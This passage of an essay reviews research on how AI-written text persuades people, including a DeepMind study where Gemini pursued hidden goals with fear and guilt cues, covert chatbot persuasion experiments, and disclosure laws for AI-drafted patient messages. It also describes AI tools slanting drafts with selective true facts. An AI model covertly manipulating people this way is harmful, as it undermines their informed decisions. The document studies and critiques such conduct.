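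An experiment like Biro's could settle much of this. Researchers could prepare some drafts that contain an error and others that are accurate but one-sided, and have a separate panel check that the two kinds are equally likely to change a patient's decision. They could then give the drafts to doctors and count how many of each kind the doctors correct. A second group of doctors could write their own replies before seeing the drafts, which would show whether the drafts changed what they meant to say.

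## How strongly AI-written text moves people

If a professional misses the slant in an AI draft, the harm depends on how much the text can change the client's mind. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which people chat with an AI model about politics, a different situation from a patient reading a surgeon's message.

Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models*, pooled seven studies that compared AI with human persuaders, with 17,422 participants in all. They found almost no average difference. Hedges' g, a measure similar to Cohen's d, was 0.02 (95% confidence interval −0.048 to 0.093). AI-written text worked about as well as text by people, which doesn't mean that it had no effect.

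The studies disagreed a good deal, and about 76% of the variation among their 12 estimates reflected real differences rather than chance. Five of the estimates were for GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which were already old when the search for studies ended in May 2025. AI seemed to do worse against human persuaders in single messages than in conversations, but only in an analysis with nearly half as many predictors as estimates, which the researchers warn may be unreliable. A larger meta-analysis by Huang and Wang, which *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* summarizes, covered 121 experiments. It also found AI and people about equal at changing attitudes and behavior, though AI was weaker at changing intentions.

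In experiments with newer models, AI tends to be more persuasive than humans. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid people to answer quiz questions while a chat partner argued for a right or a wrong answer. The quiz takers chose the answer Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders, who were also working for a bonus. When the chat partner argued for a wrong answer, the figures were 45.7% and 35.4%. The model's influence faded over repeated questions, while the human persuaders' did not.

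Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The models shifted people's political views 4.6 points more than the debaters did on a 100-point scale. They also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points, and raised more money for a charity that the canvassers' firm had worked for.

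The debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54-word replies, while the models produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited a model to roughly human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. A surgeon's 100-word message gives an AI tool much less room to use its advantage in length than a six-page settlement letter does.

### Facts, tailoring and conversation

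*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) examined what makes AI persuasive in a larger set of experiments, in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques from psychology, such as recasting an issue in terms of the listener's moral values, worked less well than simply telling the model to be persuasive. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a further 0.30 points of persuasion.

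*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) found that models advocating for election candidates relied more on relevant facts and evidence than on sophisticated psychological techniques. When the researchers stopped the models from using facts and evidence, their persuasive effect fell by more than half, according to PsyPost.

AI-written text can persuade people even when its facts are wrong. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 62% of the claims made by one version of GPT-4o were accurate when it was told to use information, compared with 78% under other instructions. Telling a model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive, so the errors may be a by-product of producing so many claims. People were also poor at noticing inaccurate claims. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no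 correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

A tool told to "help her say yes" may therefore persuade her most effectively by collecting true points in favor of the operation. A surgeon checking the message for errors is also likely to approve that kind of slant.

In the political experiments, tailoring the argument to the person added only 0.43 points on average. But those models had people's opinions and some demographic details, whereas a hospital's tool may have years of medical records and a message in which the patient explains what frightens her. The experiments don't show how much that information would add.

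Conversation mattered more than tailoring. A conversation was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message with GPT-4o, and 52% more with GPT-4.5. The differences were 2.94 and 3.60 points, so the messages alone must have moved opinion by about 7 points, which is most of the effect of a conversation. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, another experiment, found a shift of 9.74 points from AI-written messages about policy.

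### Google DeepMind's study of finance, health and public policy

Settlement and pension letters concern choices, not political opinions. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), mostly at Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, came closer to studying such choices in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They recruited 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India.

Participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. In finance, they divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one. In health, they chose between two invented supplements, the more effective of which had more side effects or less certain ones. In public policy, they supported or opposed a proposal. They then discussed the choice with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges, gave a final opinion and could act on it, for example by staking a small bonus on their investment plan.

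The researchers gave the model a hidden goal of pushing one of the options. For one group, they told it to use manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt. For another, they told it to pursue the goal without deceiving anyone or inventing information, an instruction much like "help her say yes". A third group read a set of cards instead of using the model, and the cards were slanted too. In finance, three cards praised the favored fund and three criticized the other.

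The researchers reported their results as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who didn't, and an odds ratio divides one group's odds by another's. In finance, some participants began by preferring the fund that the model or the cards opposed. Among those who talked to the model with cue instructions, 327 switched and 175 did not. Among those who read the cards, 153 switched and 282 did not:

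- odds with the model: 327 ÷ 175 = 1.869
- odds with the cards: 153 ÷ 282 = 0.543
- odds ratio: 1.869 ÷ 0.543 = 3.44

65% of people switched after talking to the model and 35% after reading the cards, so they were less than twice as likely to switch after talking to the model, even though the odds ratio was 3.44. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference. The table gives the share who switched in each area, with the odds ratio against the cards and its 95% confidence interval.

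| | Slanted cards | Model with a hidden goal only | Model also told to use cues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finance | 35% | 62%; 3.05 (2.33–3.98) | 65%; 3.44 (2.63–4.51) |
| Public policy | 31% | 46%; 1.83 (1.43–2.35) | 49%; 2.10 (1.64–2.69) |
| Health | 46% | 41%; 0.79 (0.62–1.02) | 55%; 1.42 (1.11–1.82) |

The model had the largest effect in finance and the smallest in health. The pattern was the same among people who were neutral or already leaned towards the promoted option. With cue instructions, the odds ratios for moving much further towards that option were 4.76 in finance, 1.46 in public policy and 1.04 in health. Without cue instructions, the ratios were 3.53, 1.39 and 0.73, so in health the model did worse than the cards.

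Much of the gap in odds ratios between health and finance comes from the cards, so it doesn't show that people are easy to sway about money and hard to sway about their health. The health cards, which looked like reviews from a focus group, were unusually effective. Among people who were neutral or already leaned the right way, they strengthened the preference of 58%, while the finance cards did so for only 17%. After a conversation with the model under cue instructions, the figures were 59% in health and 49% in finance. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health than on finance, perhaps because its safety training kept it close to the information in its prompt.

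The cards are also relevant here because a letter is more like a card than a chatbot. In health, a few slanted sentences on a card moved people about as much as a model that could reply.

People changed what they did with their money less than they changed their opinions. In finance, 62% of those who talked to the model with cue instructions staked some of their bonus, compared with 52% of those who read the cards. In the other two areas, the confidence intervals for spending or donating money included no difference. Results in India differed from those in the UK and the US on most measures.

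Participants in the finance setting mostly trusted the model, although it was promoting whichever fund the researchers had chosen. When asked whether its main priority was helping them make the best decision for themselves, those who used it without cue instructions gave an average answer of 3.80 out of 5.

### Why more manipulative cues did not mean more success

Akbulut and colleagues had another AI model check the replies in only the public policy conversations for eight cues: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, maligning other groups, doubt about one's surroundings, doubt about one's own perception, false promises, social pressure and false urgency. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies when the researchers had asked for cues, and in 8.8% when they had not.

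Instructing the model to use cues such as appeals to fear or guilt more than tripled their frequency, but did not significantly change the share of people who switched sides on policy (49% with the instruction, 46% without). Some cues may put people off. People were less likely to end up agreeing with the model when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it maligned a group or cast doubt on other sources. But these are only correlations. The model may have appealed to fear because people were already resisting, in which case their resistance would explain why they didn't end up agreeing.

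The count is also rough. The AI judge was right about 95% of the time on clear examples, but it agreed with human reviewers only 57% of the time on a set of difficult ones. In health, however, the cue instructions did raise the share of people who switched, from 41% to 55%. There is no count for health, so it is unclear whether the cues themselves were responsible.

A more basic explanation is that the model could be one-sided without using any of the eight cues, because none of them covers choosing favorable facts or leaving out unfavorable ones. A reply that gave "90 survive" and never mentioned another treatment would count as free of manipulative cues. The model had a side to push in every conversation, so 8.8% is not the share of replies that were slanted. A hospital that screened its drafts for these cues would at best catch "I would not let you down now" and would miss most of the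 slant described in earlier sections.

*When LLMs Manipulate* (Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues, 2026) reports clearer effects from cues in an October study of 120 people. Wording that claimed the authority of experts or officials had the strongest effect. It scored 0.58 on an index of compliance, trust and emotional reaction, compared with 0.22 for neutral wording. This would matter for letters from doctors, which carry authority however they are worded.

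But the study is weak evidence. The participants, who were 28.6 years old on average, came from academic mailing lists and professional online groups. The researchers produced the manipulative messages with their own software. The paper also gives two different values, 0.71 and 0.90, for the correlation between the strength of the manipulation and the index.

### From a chatbot to a letter from one's own doctor

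The persuaders in nearly all of these experiments were strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that much written persuasion takes place within relationships, as when doctors message their patients, and that this can make it unusually effective. The surgeon's patient also has no reason to be wary, whereas participants in the election experiments by Lin and colleagues knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025).

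A professional title alone may add little. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports an experiment in which 955 people became less confident in poorly supported beliefs after talking to an AI model. There was no significant difference in effect between presenting the model as an AI tool and presenting it as a human expert. But an unknown expert is very different from a surgeon who has treated someone for six years. People also discount a source they think is biased, as *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* showed for politics. A pension client who knows how the adviser earns money may therefore read the letter more skeptically.

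Higher stakes could make AI-written text more or less persuasive. A patient facing a one in ten risk of death will probably read the message several times, talk to her family and call with questions, which participants in a 15-minute online study have little reason to do. She may also be too frightened to look for what is missing. Knowledge should help, since AI's advantage over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less, but most patients considering an operation for the first time know very little about it.

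In the 2026 political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 within five to ten months. This is reassuring about distant elections, but much less so about letters that ask for a signature. An operation, a settlement and an annuity are all hard to undo, so the influence has to last only until the patient or client signs.

The best test in ordinary life showed a very small effect. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 Americans a chatbot for everyday use. For some of them, whenever universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) came up naturally, the chatbot covertly argued against their view of it. After eight weeks, their views had moved by 0.034 standard deviations. One openly persuasive conversation moved another group's views by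 0.36 standard deviations.

The hidden effort to persuade people about basic income failed largely because the subject rarely came up. Only 60% of the people it targeted had a conversation that mentioned basic income. Even if the whole effect came from them, it averaged only 0.057 standard deviations per person, though many of them saw only a remark or two. A surgeon's message is entirely about the operation, and the patient will almost certainly read it, so it doesn't have this problem.

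A smaller test in the same project is a better guide. Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which presented either a favorable or a balanced view. The favorable version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, about enough to raise support from 50% to 57%, and some of the effect remained three weeks later. As with a slanted letter, the topic was fixed, the slant was hidden, and the comparison was with a balanced account. But this was a conversation, and it didn't end in a decision.

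One study comes closer to the pension adviser's case. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, asked 400 South Korean employees with workplace pensions to divide an imaginary balance among eleven products, with a bonus that depended on performance. Each then saw one of two AI-written recommendations, one cautious and one aggressive, and could revise the plan. About 37% of the difference between the recommendations showed up in the final portfolios. If one recommendation put 60% into risky products and the other put 20%, the share in risky products would differ by about 15 percentage points between the two groups' final portfolios.

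In Choi and colleagues' study, adding a paragraph that explained the AI's recommendation made no detectable difference. What the AI recommended mattered more than how it justified the advice. This is consistent with the experiment in which far more people favored an annuity described as income than one described as an investment, because the added explanation didn't redescribe the products. Participants also knew that the advice came from AI. The same figures in a letter from their own adviser might have moved them more.

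A limited search of the medical literature found no experiment that measured what real patients decided after receiving AI-drafted messages from their own clinicians. The search did not cover law or finance, where such a study may exist. The hospital studies of real drafts mostly examined what staff did. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues, for example, studied which drafts clinicians used and how they changed them. Choi and colleagues mention a 2026 field experiment by Yang and colleagues in which savings bank customers received AI advice before investing, but that advice came from a purpose-built system rather than in a letter from an adviser.

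Trials of other digital messages suggest that real patients are hard to influence. *The Effectiveness of Digital Interventions to Increase Preventive Care Uptake*, a review of research on older adults, found 12 trials of automated communication such as portal messages, texts and calls. Only four of the interventions significantly raised vaccination or screening rates. Booking an appointment is a much smaller decision than agreeing to an operation already under discussion, but it is harder to bring about in one way, because the patient has to take the first step.

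The missing experiment would not be hard to design. *Bridging the Gap* describes a 2022 trial in which researchers randomly sent patients either the usual portal message about mammograms and diabetes tests or a redesigned one, then counted how many of those who opened it made an appointment. A hospital could do the same with a balanced AI draft and a slanted one. An ethics committee might allow this for a routine screening test, but would be very unlikely to allow it for an operation that kills one patient in ten.

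Until someone runs such a trial, any figure for the effect of the surgeon's message is a guess. The effect would depend heavily on how many patients are undecided, because a slanted message probably makes little difference to most patients and a large difference to the few who could go either way. An odds ratio of 1.42, the largest that the DeepMind study found for switching in health, would raise agreement from 50% to 59%, but from 90% to only 93%.

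### Why a change of mind is not yet evidence of manipulation

Akbulut and colleagues call their main measure "persuasive efficacy" rather than manipulative efficacy because it counts everyone who changed their mind, whatever the reason. A participant who moved money into the steady fund after learning that it spread the risk across 500 companies had a reason to do so. In the quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues, people followed Claude's advice most often, 88.6% of the time, when it argued for the correct answer, which is the kind of influence one wants from an adviser.

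An attempt at manipulation can also fail and still be objectionable. Under the DeepMind researchers' definition, which draws partly on Noggle's idea of a faulty mental state, manipulation depends on whether the influence undermines a person's reasoning, and the size of the effect doesn't settle that.

AI persuades mainly with factual claims, but this may not be reassuring, because readers in these experiments were influenced about equally by accurate and inaccurate ones. Hackenburg and colleagues say their data can't rule out that readers took the number of claims as a sign of a strong case. If so, ten true sentences in favor of an operation could impress a patient in the same way, even if the message leaves out the two best reasons against it.

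A better test would measure what people understand as well as what they choose. After the patient reads the surgeon's message, researchers could ask her how many of every 100 people die and what would probably happen if she refused. They could then give her a balanced version and ask her to decide again. If she had the numbers wrong, or changed her answer after seeing what the first message left out, that would be much stronger evidence of manipulation than her original yes. The DeepMind study had no group that read balanced information, so it can't show how many of the 65% who switched funds would still have switched after reading both sides.

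## Does telling people that AI helped put things right?

An honest surgeon could disclose at least three things about the message to the patient:

> An AI tool wrote the first draft of this message.

> I asked the tool for a message that would help you say yes.

> This hospital earns more if you have the operation.

These lines disclose who or what wrote the message, why it was sent and whose interests it serves. Most of the surveys, experiments and new laws deal with authorship, but if the message is slanted, knowing the author probably helps the patient least of the three.

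### What the patient could do with each disclosure

To correct for a slant, a reader needs to know that it exists, which way it leans and roughly how far. The AI-authorship label gives her none of this, because balanced and slanted drafts would carry the same label. If the label makes her warier, she will be as wary of "90 survive and 10 die" as of "90 survive". In the experiment where AI-written policy messages moved opinion by 9.74 points, telling readers that AI was the author didn't make the messages less persuasive. Warnings didn't protect people who wrote with a biased assistant either.

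A patient who reads the purpose line knows which choice the message favours, and can ask what the surgeon would have put in a message meant to help her say no. But few surgeons would be willing to send that line, so a duty to disclose purpose would work mainly by discouraging them from asking for a slanted message. The duty would fail when the AI slanted a message without being asked. A surgeon who asked only for an explanation, and received the survival figure alone, could truthfully write "I asked the tool to explain the operation". The patient would then trust the slanted message more than she would have without the disclosure.

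Disclosing a financial interest helps when it clearly favors one option. A pension client who knows that the adviser earns 1% a year on the fund and nothing on the annuity can guess which product the letter might favor. The lawyer's client knows about the one-third fee but can't tell whether it gives the lawyer a reason to settle, because that depends on what else the lawyer could do with the time. A salaried surgeon may have no personal stake to disclose.

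This kind of disclosure can also backfire. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it.

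The surgeon can help the patient more by adding the number of deaths and what will probably happen without the operation. The patient then doesn't have to guess these facts from the surgeon's motives.

### What patients and doctors want

In a Pew survey of 3,488 US adults from June 2026, 72% said it was extremely or very important that a healthcare provider tell them about using AI in their care (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026, *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*). The survey also found that 53% felt they had little or no say over whether a provider used AI, and 63% wanted more say.

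Pew Research Center (2026) asked half the sample, 1,737 people, about particular tasks. The share who wanted to know about AI use was:

- analyzing scans: 81%
- making a diagnosis: 81%
- explaining lab results: 80%
- taking notes during an appointment: 72%
- ordering prescription refills: 64%
- scheduling an appointment: 56%

Drafting messages wasn't on the list. Explaining lab results is the closest item, and a message about an operation matters at least as much. But it's easy to answer yes in a survey, and the answers don't show what people would do with the information.

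Interviews show more disagreement. In *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, one patient said of the doctor, "It's his tool, he doesn't need to tell me." Another wanted to know when AI had influenced the physician's opinion. In an Australian survey, *Consumer Attitudes Towards AI in Digital Health* (2026), 42.2% said that suspecting AI had written a summary would lower their trust in it, while 24.7% disagreed. In the same survey, 90.9% agreed that clinicians should be responsible for the accuracy of AI output.

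Hu and colleagues interviewed 21 physicians about a drafting pilot, and the physicians also raised transparency and patient consent. They worried that patients might misunderstand the AI's role, and they placed ethical responsibility mainly on the people using the tool. A short label could cause that misunderstanding. Patients who see "AI wrote this" may think that no doctor read the message, and those who see "reviewed by your doctor" may think the doctor read it more carefully than was the case.

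### What a label costs

*Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) tested authorship labels on members of a patient advisory committee at Duke University's health system in North Carolina. Of 2,511 members, 1,455 responded. They read imaginary exchanges about a prescription refill, a drug's side effect and a possible cancer on a scan. Physicians wrote some of the replies, and GPT-3.5 wrote the others, with minimal changes by physicians. Each reply was labelled as written by a person, labelled as written by AI, or left unlabelled. The researchers varied the author and the label separately, so some labels were false.

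On five-point scales, respondents rated the AI's replies 0.30 points higher than human-written ones for satisfaction, 0.28 higher for usefulness and 0.43 higher for how cared for they felt. An AI label lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points compared with a human label and by 0.09 compared with no label, regardless of who wrote the reply. Satisfaction did not differ significantly between a human label and no label, perhaps because people assume a human author unless they learn otherwise.

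| | Satisfied with the exchange |
| --- | --- |
| AI wrote the reply | 85.0% |
| A physician wrote the reply | 75.6% |
| Label named AI | 78.0% |
| No label | 81.0% |
| Label named a person | 82.0% |

The study found no sign that the label's effect depended on who actually wrote the reply or how serious the topic was. If the effects of label and author simply add up, an honestly labeled AI draft would still score about 0.2 points higher than a doctor's own unlabeled reply. A hospital gains very little patient satisfaction by hiding AI authorship.

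The study dates from late 2023, and 80.5% of the respondents whose education level was recorded had a college degree. It also measured how people felt about the replies but did not test whether a label helped them notice a missing fact.

Labels can be slanted too. The Duke team wrote five labels meant to disclose AI use while keeping patients comfortable with it, and asked respondents to rank them. The most popular, with 33% of first choices, was "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools". If the doctor barely changed the draft, "Software wrote this message and Dr. T. approved it" would be more accurate, though probably less popular.

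A larger penalty appears when doctors advertise that they use AI. Reis, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, showed advertisements for fictional family doctors to 1,030 Americans. Some advertisements said that the doctor uses AI for diagnostics and therapy, and others said that the doctor never does. Participants rated the doctors who used AI as less warm and less competent. Judging by the reported statistics, they were also less willing to make an appointment with those doctors and to follow their treatment plans, by a little over half a standard deviation in each case. The penalty was larger among people under 45 on nearly every measure, though the researchers hadn't planned that analysis.

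The comparison was with doctors who said they never use AI, so it may overstate the harm of disclosure for a doctor who would otherwise say nothing. The advertisements also concerned diagnosis and treatment, not letters. An earlier experiment with more than 1,200 participants, described by the University of Würzburg, included administrative AI, which is closer to drafting. Participants' average willingness to make an appointment was 3.61 in the control group, 3.32 for administrative AI and 3.16 for diagnostic AI, according to Patient Care Online's *Study Sheds Light on Public Perception of Physicians Who Use AI*. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* reviews earlier work and reports that some other experiments found no such penalty.

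In the 2026 experiment, people were also more likely to want a second opinion when the doctor used AI. That would protect the surgeon's patient if the message she received was slanted. But a patient who received a fair message would react the same way, and might put off an operation she needs.

### California's exemption for reviewed messages

*California Assembly Bill 3030* (AGORA, 2024) applies to health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write to patients about their health. These letters and emails must begin with a prominent statement that AI generated them, and must explain how to reach a person. The law does not cover messages about scheduling or billing. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) still listed the requirement as existing law in August 2026.

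The law exempts any message "read and reviewed by a human licensed or certified health care provider". The surgeon's message therefore needs no label, however slanted it is. A licensed nurse's review would also exempt it. The law doesn't define "reviewed", so it is unclear whether a ten-second look would be enough.

The exemption is partly sensible because it gives hospitals a reason to have a clinician check what AI writes. But it treats this review as a substitute for telling the patient, and the doctors in Biro's experiment missed two-thirds of the flawed drafts.

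UC San Diego Health discloses AI drafting even when a doctor has reviewed the message. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Should health systems disclose when they’re using AI?*, the health system tells patients that part of a message "was generated automatically and was reviewed and edited by" the named physician. Members of its AI committee had debated whether the disclosure was necessary, since clinicians already use other shortcuts. That line would be false if a doctor sent the draft unchanged.

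In September 2026 California's governor signed further AI laws. *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026) reports that they let doctors use their professional judgment when AI tools are used in patient care. This helps a surgeon who wants to overrule a slanted draft, but it doesn't help the patient if the surgeon misses the slant. The same package bars lawyers from handing core legal work, such as drafting briefs, to AI.

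Texas has a broader disclosure rule. Ashoo quotes it as requiring providers to disclose AI "used in relation to health care service or treatment", which could well cover an approved draft. A 2025 Italian law could also cover one, since it requires disclosure whenever clinicians use AI in a patient's care, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*. As described, both rules concern the use of AI, so a surgeon could apparently comply without mentioning the request to "help her say yes".

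### The European ban on manipulative AI

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to regulating purpose. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned the sale or use of an AI system when all of these conditions hold:

- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The aim or effect is to materially distort people's behavior by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
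- Someone makes a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
- The decision causes significant harm to that person or someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

The surgeon's message might meet the first condition, because the surgeon asked for wording that would produce a yes. The other conditions are harder to meet. "90 survive" may not appreciably impair the patient's ability to decide, since she can work out the deaths herself, and nobody can easily show that she would have refused after a balanced message. Death is a significant harm, but if the operation was her best chance, a court might not regard agreeing to it as a decision likely to harm her. The Act's preamble also says that the ban should not affect lawful medical practices that meet medical standards, such as psychological treatment and physical rehabilitation.

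The settlement letter has a similar problem. In the version where the client has a 70% chance of winning, settling costs the client 5,000 on average, and it is doubtful whether that counts as significant harm. When the AI tool slants a draft without being asked, it is uncertain whether even the first condition is met, because that condition includes the word "purposefully".

The ban would be easier to apply to a vendor than to a surgeon. Suppose a company tuned its drafting tool to persuade patients to accept operations they didn't need, much as Practice Fusion built its alert to increase opioid prescriptions. The purpose, the effect on decisions and the harm would all be easier to prove across thousands of patients than from one surgeon's letter.

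The Act's transparency duties, in Article 50, began to apply on August 2, 2026. As the European Commission summarizes them, they include these:

- Providers must design AI systems so that people know when they are interacting with one directly.
- Providers must add marks that let software detect AI-generated content.
- Organizations that use AI must disclose AI-written publications on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed them or has editorial control.

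The surgeon uses the AI system, so the patient isn't interacting with it. A private message about her operation isn't a publication on a matter of public interest. The draft may carry a mark that software can detect, but she won't see it when she reads the message on her phone. These duties therefore don't require the surgeon to tell her that AI helped.

The Commission's guidelines set a higher standard for review than California's law. According to Reed Smith's *Always read the label*, human review of a public-interest text means deliberately examining its substance, with relevant knowledge and professional judgment. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* adds that the exemption is lost if AI materially changes the text after sign-off. California could borrow both ideas to stop a clinic from treating a quick click as review. But a surgeon can examine a message carefully and still see nothing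 wrong with "90 survive".

A slanted letter that a doctor has approved therefore falls outside California's disclosure rule and the European transparency duties. It probably falls outside the European ban too, unless the harm is serious and provable. The older duties of consent law and professional conduct still apply.

### The framework by Mello and colleagues

Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, and her colleagues have proposed a way to decide which AI tools patients should be told about. They concentrated on tools with human oversight, including drafting software, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025). Doctors don't usually tell patients about older decision aids, such as software that reads electrocardiograms. But informed consent law covers what would matter to a reasonable patient, and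 Mello and her colleagues cite survey evidence that many patients would think differently about their care if they knew AI had guided it.

According to the framework, as quoted by Ashoo, the duty to notify depends on how serious the physical risk is and on whether patients have "a meaningful opportunity to exercise agency" in response. A scheduling tool poses little physical risk, so the framework gives little reason to mention it, although 56% of Pew's respondents would want to know.

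The surgeon's draft carries more risk. Suppose a slanted message raised agreement from 50 to 59 in every 100 patients, as in the earlier illustration. Nine more people would have the operation, and about one of them would die. That isn't the net harm, since some of the other eight might live longer because of the operation, but the wording has physical consequences. The patient can also act on a notice by asking questions, seeking a second opinion or refusing.

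The patient's useful options depend on what the notice discloses. If she learns only that AI helped, she could ask for a message that the surgeon wrote alone, but that might be just as slanted. If she learns that the surgeon asked the AI for a message that would get her to agree, she can ask about the risks and the alternatives. The framework is about tools, but its second factor supports disclosing the message's purpose more strongly than disclosing who wrote it.

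### For and against telling everyone

*Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency* argues for disclosure mainly because patients say they want it, which it considers a stronger reason than hypothetical worries about harm. It also rejects the comparison between AI and a colleague's advice, because AI tools are harder to explain and usually prompt an action, and clinicians seldom ask for them. Cavalier and colleagues add that the source of information is relevant to a patient's care, and that hiding it would worsen the power imbalance between patient and clinician.

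Another reason to disclose AI's help is specific to letters. The patient takes "We have been through a lot together in six years" as her surgeon's own words. A line saying that AI helped write the letter would correct that belief, even if it didn't supply a missing death rate. The case for disclosing authorship is strongest for messages like this one, which rely on the relationship.

Skeptics doubt that a notice that AI helped write a message would inform any decision. Cavalier and colleagues cite Blumenthal-Barby's argument that a bare notice will mean little to patients, while a full account of the technology may overwhelm them. In *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*, a focus group study, physicians worried about overload and extra paperwork, and a bioinformatician asked whether surgeons should also need permission for each type of suture. The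 comparison works for many uses of AI but not for drafting messages to patients, because a message can influence whether a patient agrees to an operation and the type of suture doesn't.

Some writers think disclosure should depend on what the AI did. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* suggests that clinicians may not need to notify each patient when AI corrects the grammar of a text the clinician has approved, but do need to when AI ranks the options. *Accountability for large language models in health care* recommends that hospitals tell patients when AI shapes the structure of consent information, because order and emphasis can sway a decision. A surgeon could write, "AI software chose the order and most of the wording, and I checked the facts." That is more informative than "AI helped", and it makes clear that nobody checked the emphasis.

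Even a good notice that AI helped write a message leaves the patient to find any slant herself. The Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care* describes an editorial by Kayte Spector-Bagdady and Alex John London, who argue that informed consent can't replace rigorous standards for safe, effective and fair AI. Hospitals should meet those standards before considering which choices to offer patients.

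Mello and colleagues also want health organizations to be open about their use of AI in general and to involve patients in overseeing it. A hospital could do both by publishing its standing prompts and letting a committee of patients review them. Such a committee at Emory could have objected to the line "Simply respond with a request that the patient schedule an appointment". A patient who knew only that AI had helped with her message would not have known that the line existed.

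## Tests for a draft, tried on hard cases

A surgeon does more for the patient by correcting a slanted draft than by telling her that AI wrote it. The philosophers' disagreement about manipulation leaves the surgeon without a single rule for spotting the slant, but the arguments on all sides suggest five practical tests:

- disclosure: could the professional tell the reader why the message uses these words?
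- reversal: would the reader make the same choice after reading the opposite frame?
- omission: does the draft leave out anything that would matter to this reader?
- feeling: does it raise more fear or hope than the facts warrant?
- goal: whose aim does the wording serve?

The disclosure test comes from political philosophy. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularized nudging, took from John Rawls the principle that a government shouldn't adopt a policy it would be unwilling to defend in public. Anthropic applies a similar standard to Claude, treating any influence that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign. A surgeon would be uncomfortable writing, "I mentioned our six years together so that you would feel bad about refusing." But a surgeon who is certain that the operation is right may willingly admit to writing "90 survive" as encouragement. The surgeon may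 also not know why an AI draft includes a particular sentence, and should then delete it unless there is a good reason to keep it.

The reversal test applies Kahneman and Tversky's advice to look at a decision in more than one frame. Allen, Levy and Wilkinson (2025), in *Empowering Patient Autonomy*, similarly propose checking whether a patient's choice stays the same when she reconsiders it. But the surgeon has to approve the draft before the patient has made any choice. A hospital could randomly send patients one of two versions, but it would need about 480 people in each group, all facing the same decision, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in agreement from 50% to 59%. Undecided patients may also change their minds for reasons that have little to do with the wording.

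The omission test comes from consent law and is the easiest to apply. *Augmenting research consent* (Allen, Schaefer and colleagues, 2024) suggests a way to build it into software that recruits people for medical studies. The AI tool would answer questions freely, but inside a fixed program that mentions every required fact at least once. A hospital could do the same for deaths, alternatives and the likely result of doing nothing. A letter that mentions the deaths only once, on the fourth page, would still pass the test.

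The feeling test follows Noggle's idea that an emotion can suit a situation or not. It works best in extreme cases, because nobody can say exactly how frightened a person should be of a one-in-ten chance of dying.

The goal test draws on the rule that clients set the objectives of their own cases, and on Klenk's account of manipulation as indifference to the other person's reasons. But it assumes the reader already has a goal. Allen, Levy and Wilkinson discuss "formative autonomy", the idea that people partly work out what they value by choosing. A patient who has never had to weigh a longer life against an easier one may have no settled preference for the surgeon to follow.

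### A patient who refuses a life-saving treatment

Suppose another patient refuses treatment for a serious infection. The recovery rate is 95% with treatment and 10% without it. Her doctor has explained this once, and an AI tool now offers a message about a woman of the same age who refused treatment, died and left two children.

If the story is true, the message may pass the feeling test, because the danger is extreme. The doctor could also pass the disclosure test by writing, "I am telling you this because I am frightened for you." The goal test depends on why she refused, so the doctor has to ask her. If she wrongly believes that the drug causes infertility, she probably still wants to live, and changing her mind serves that goal. If her religion forbids the treatment and she accepts that she may die, the story is an attempt to wear her down.

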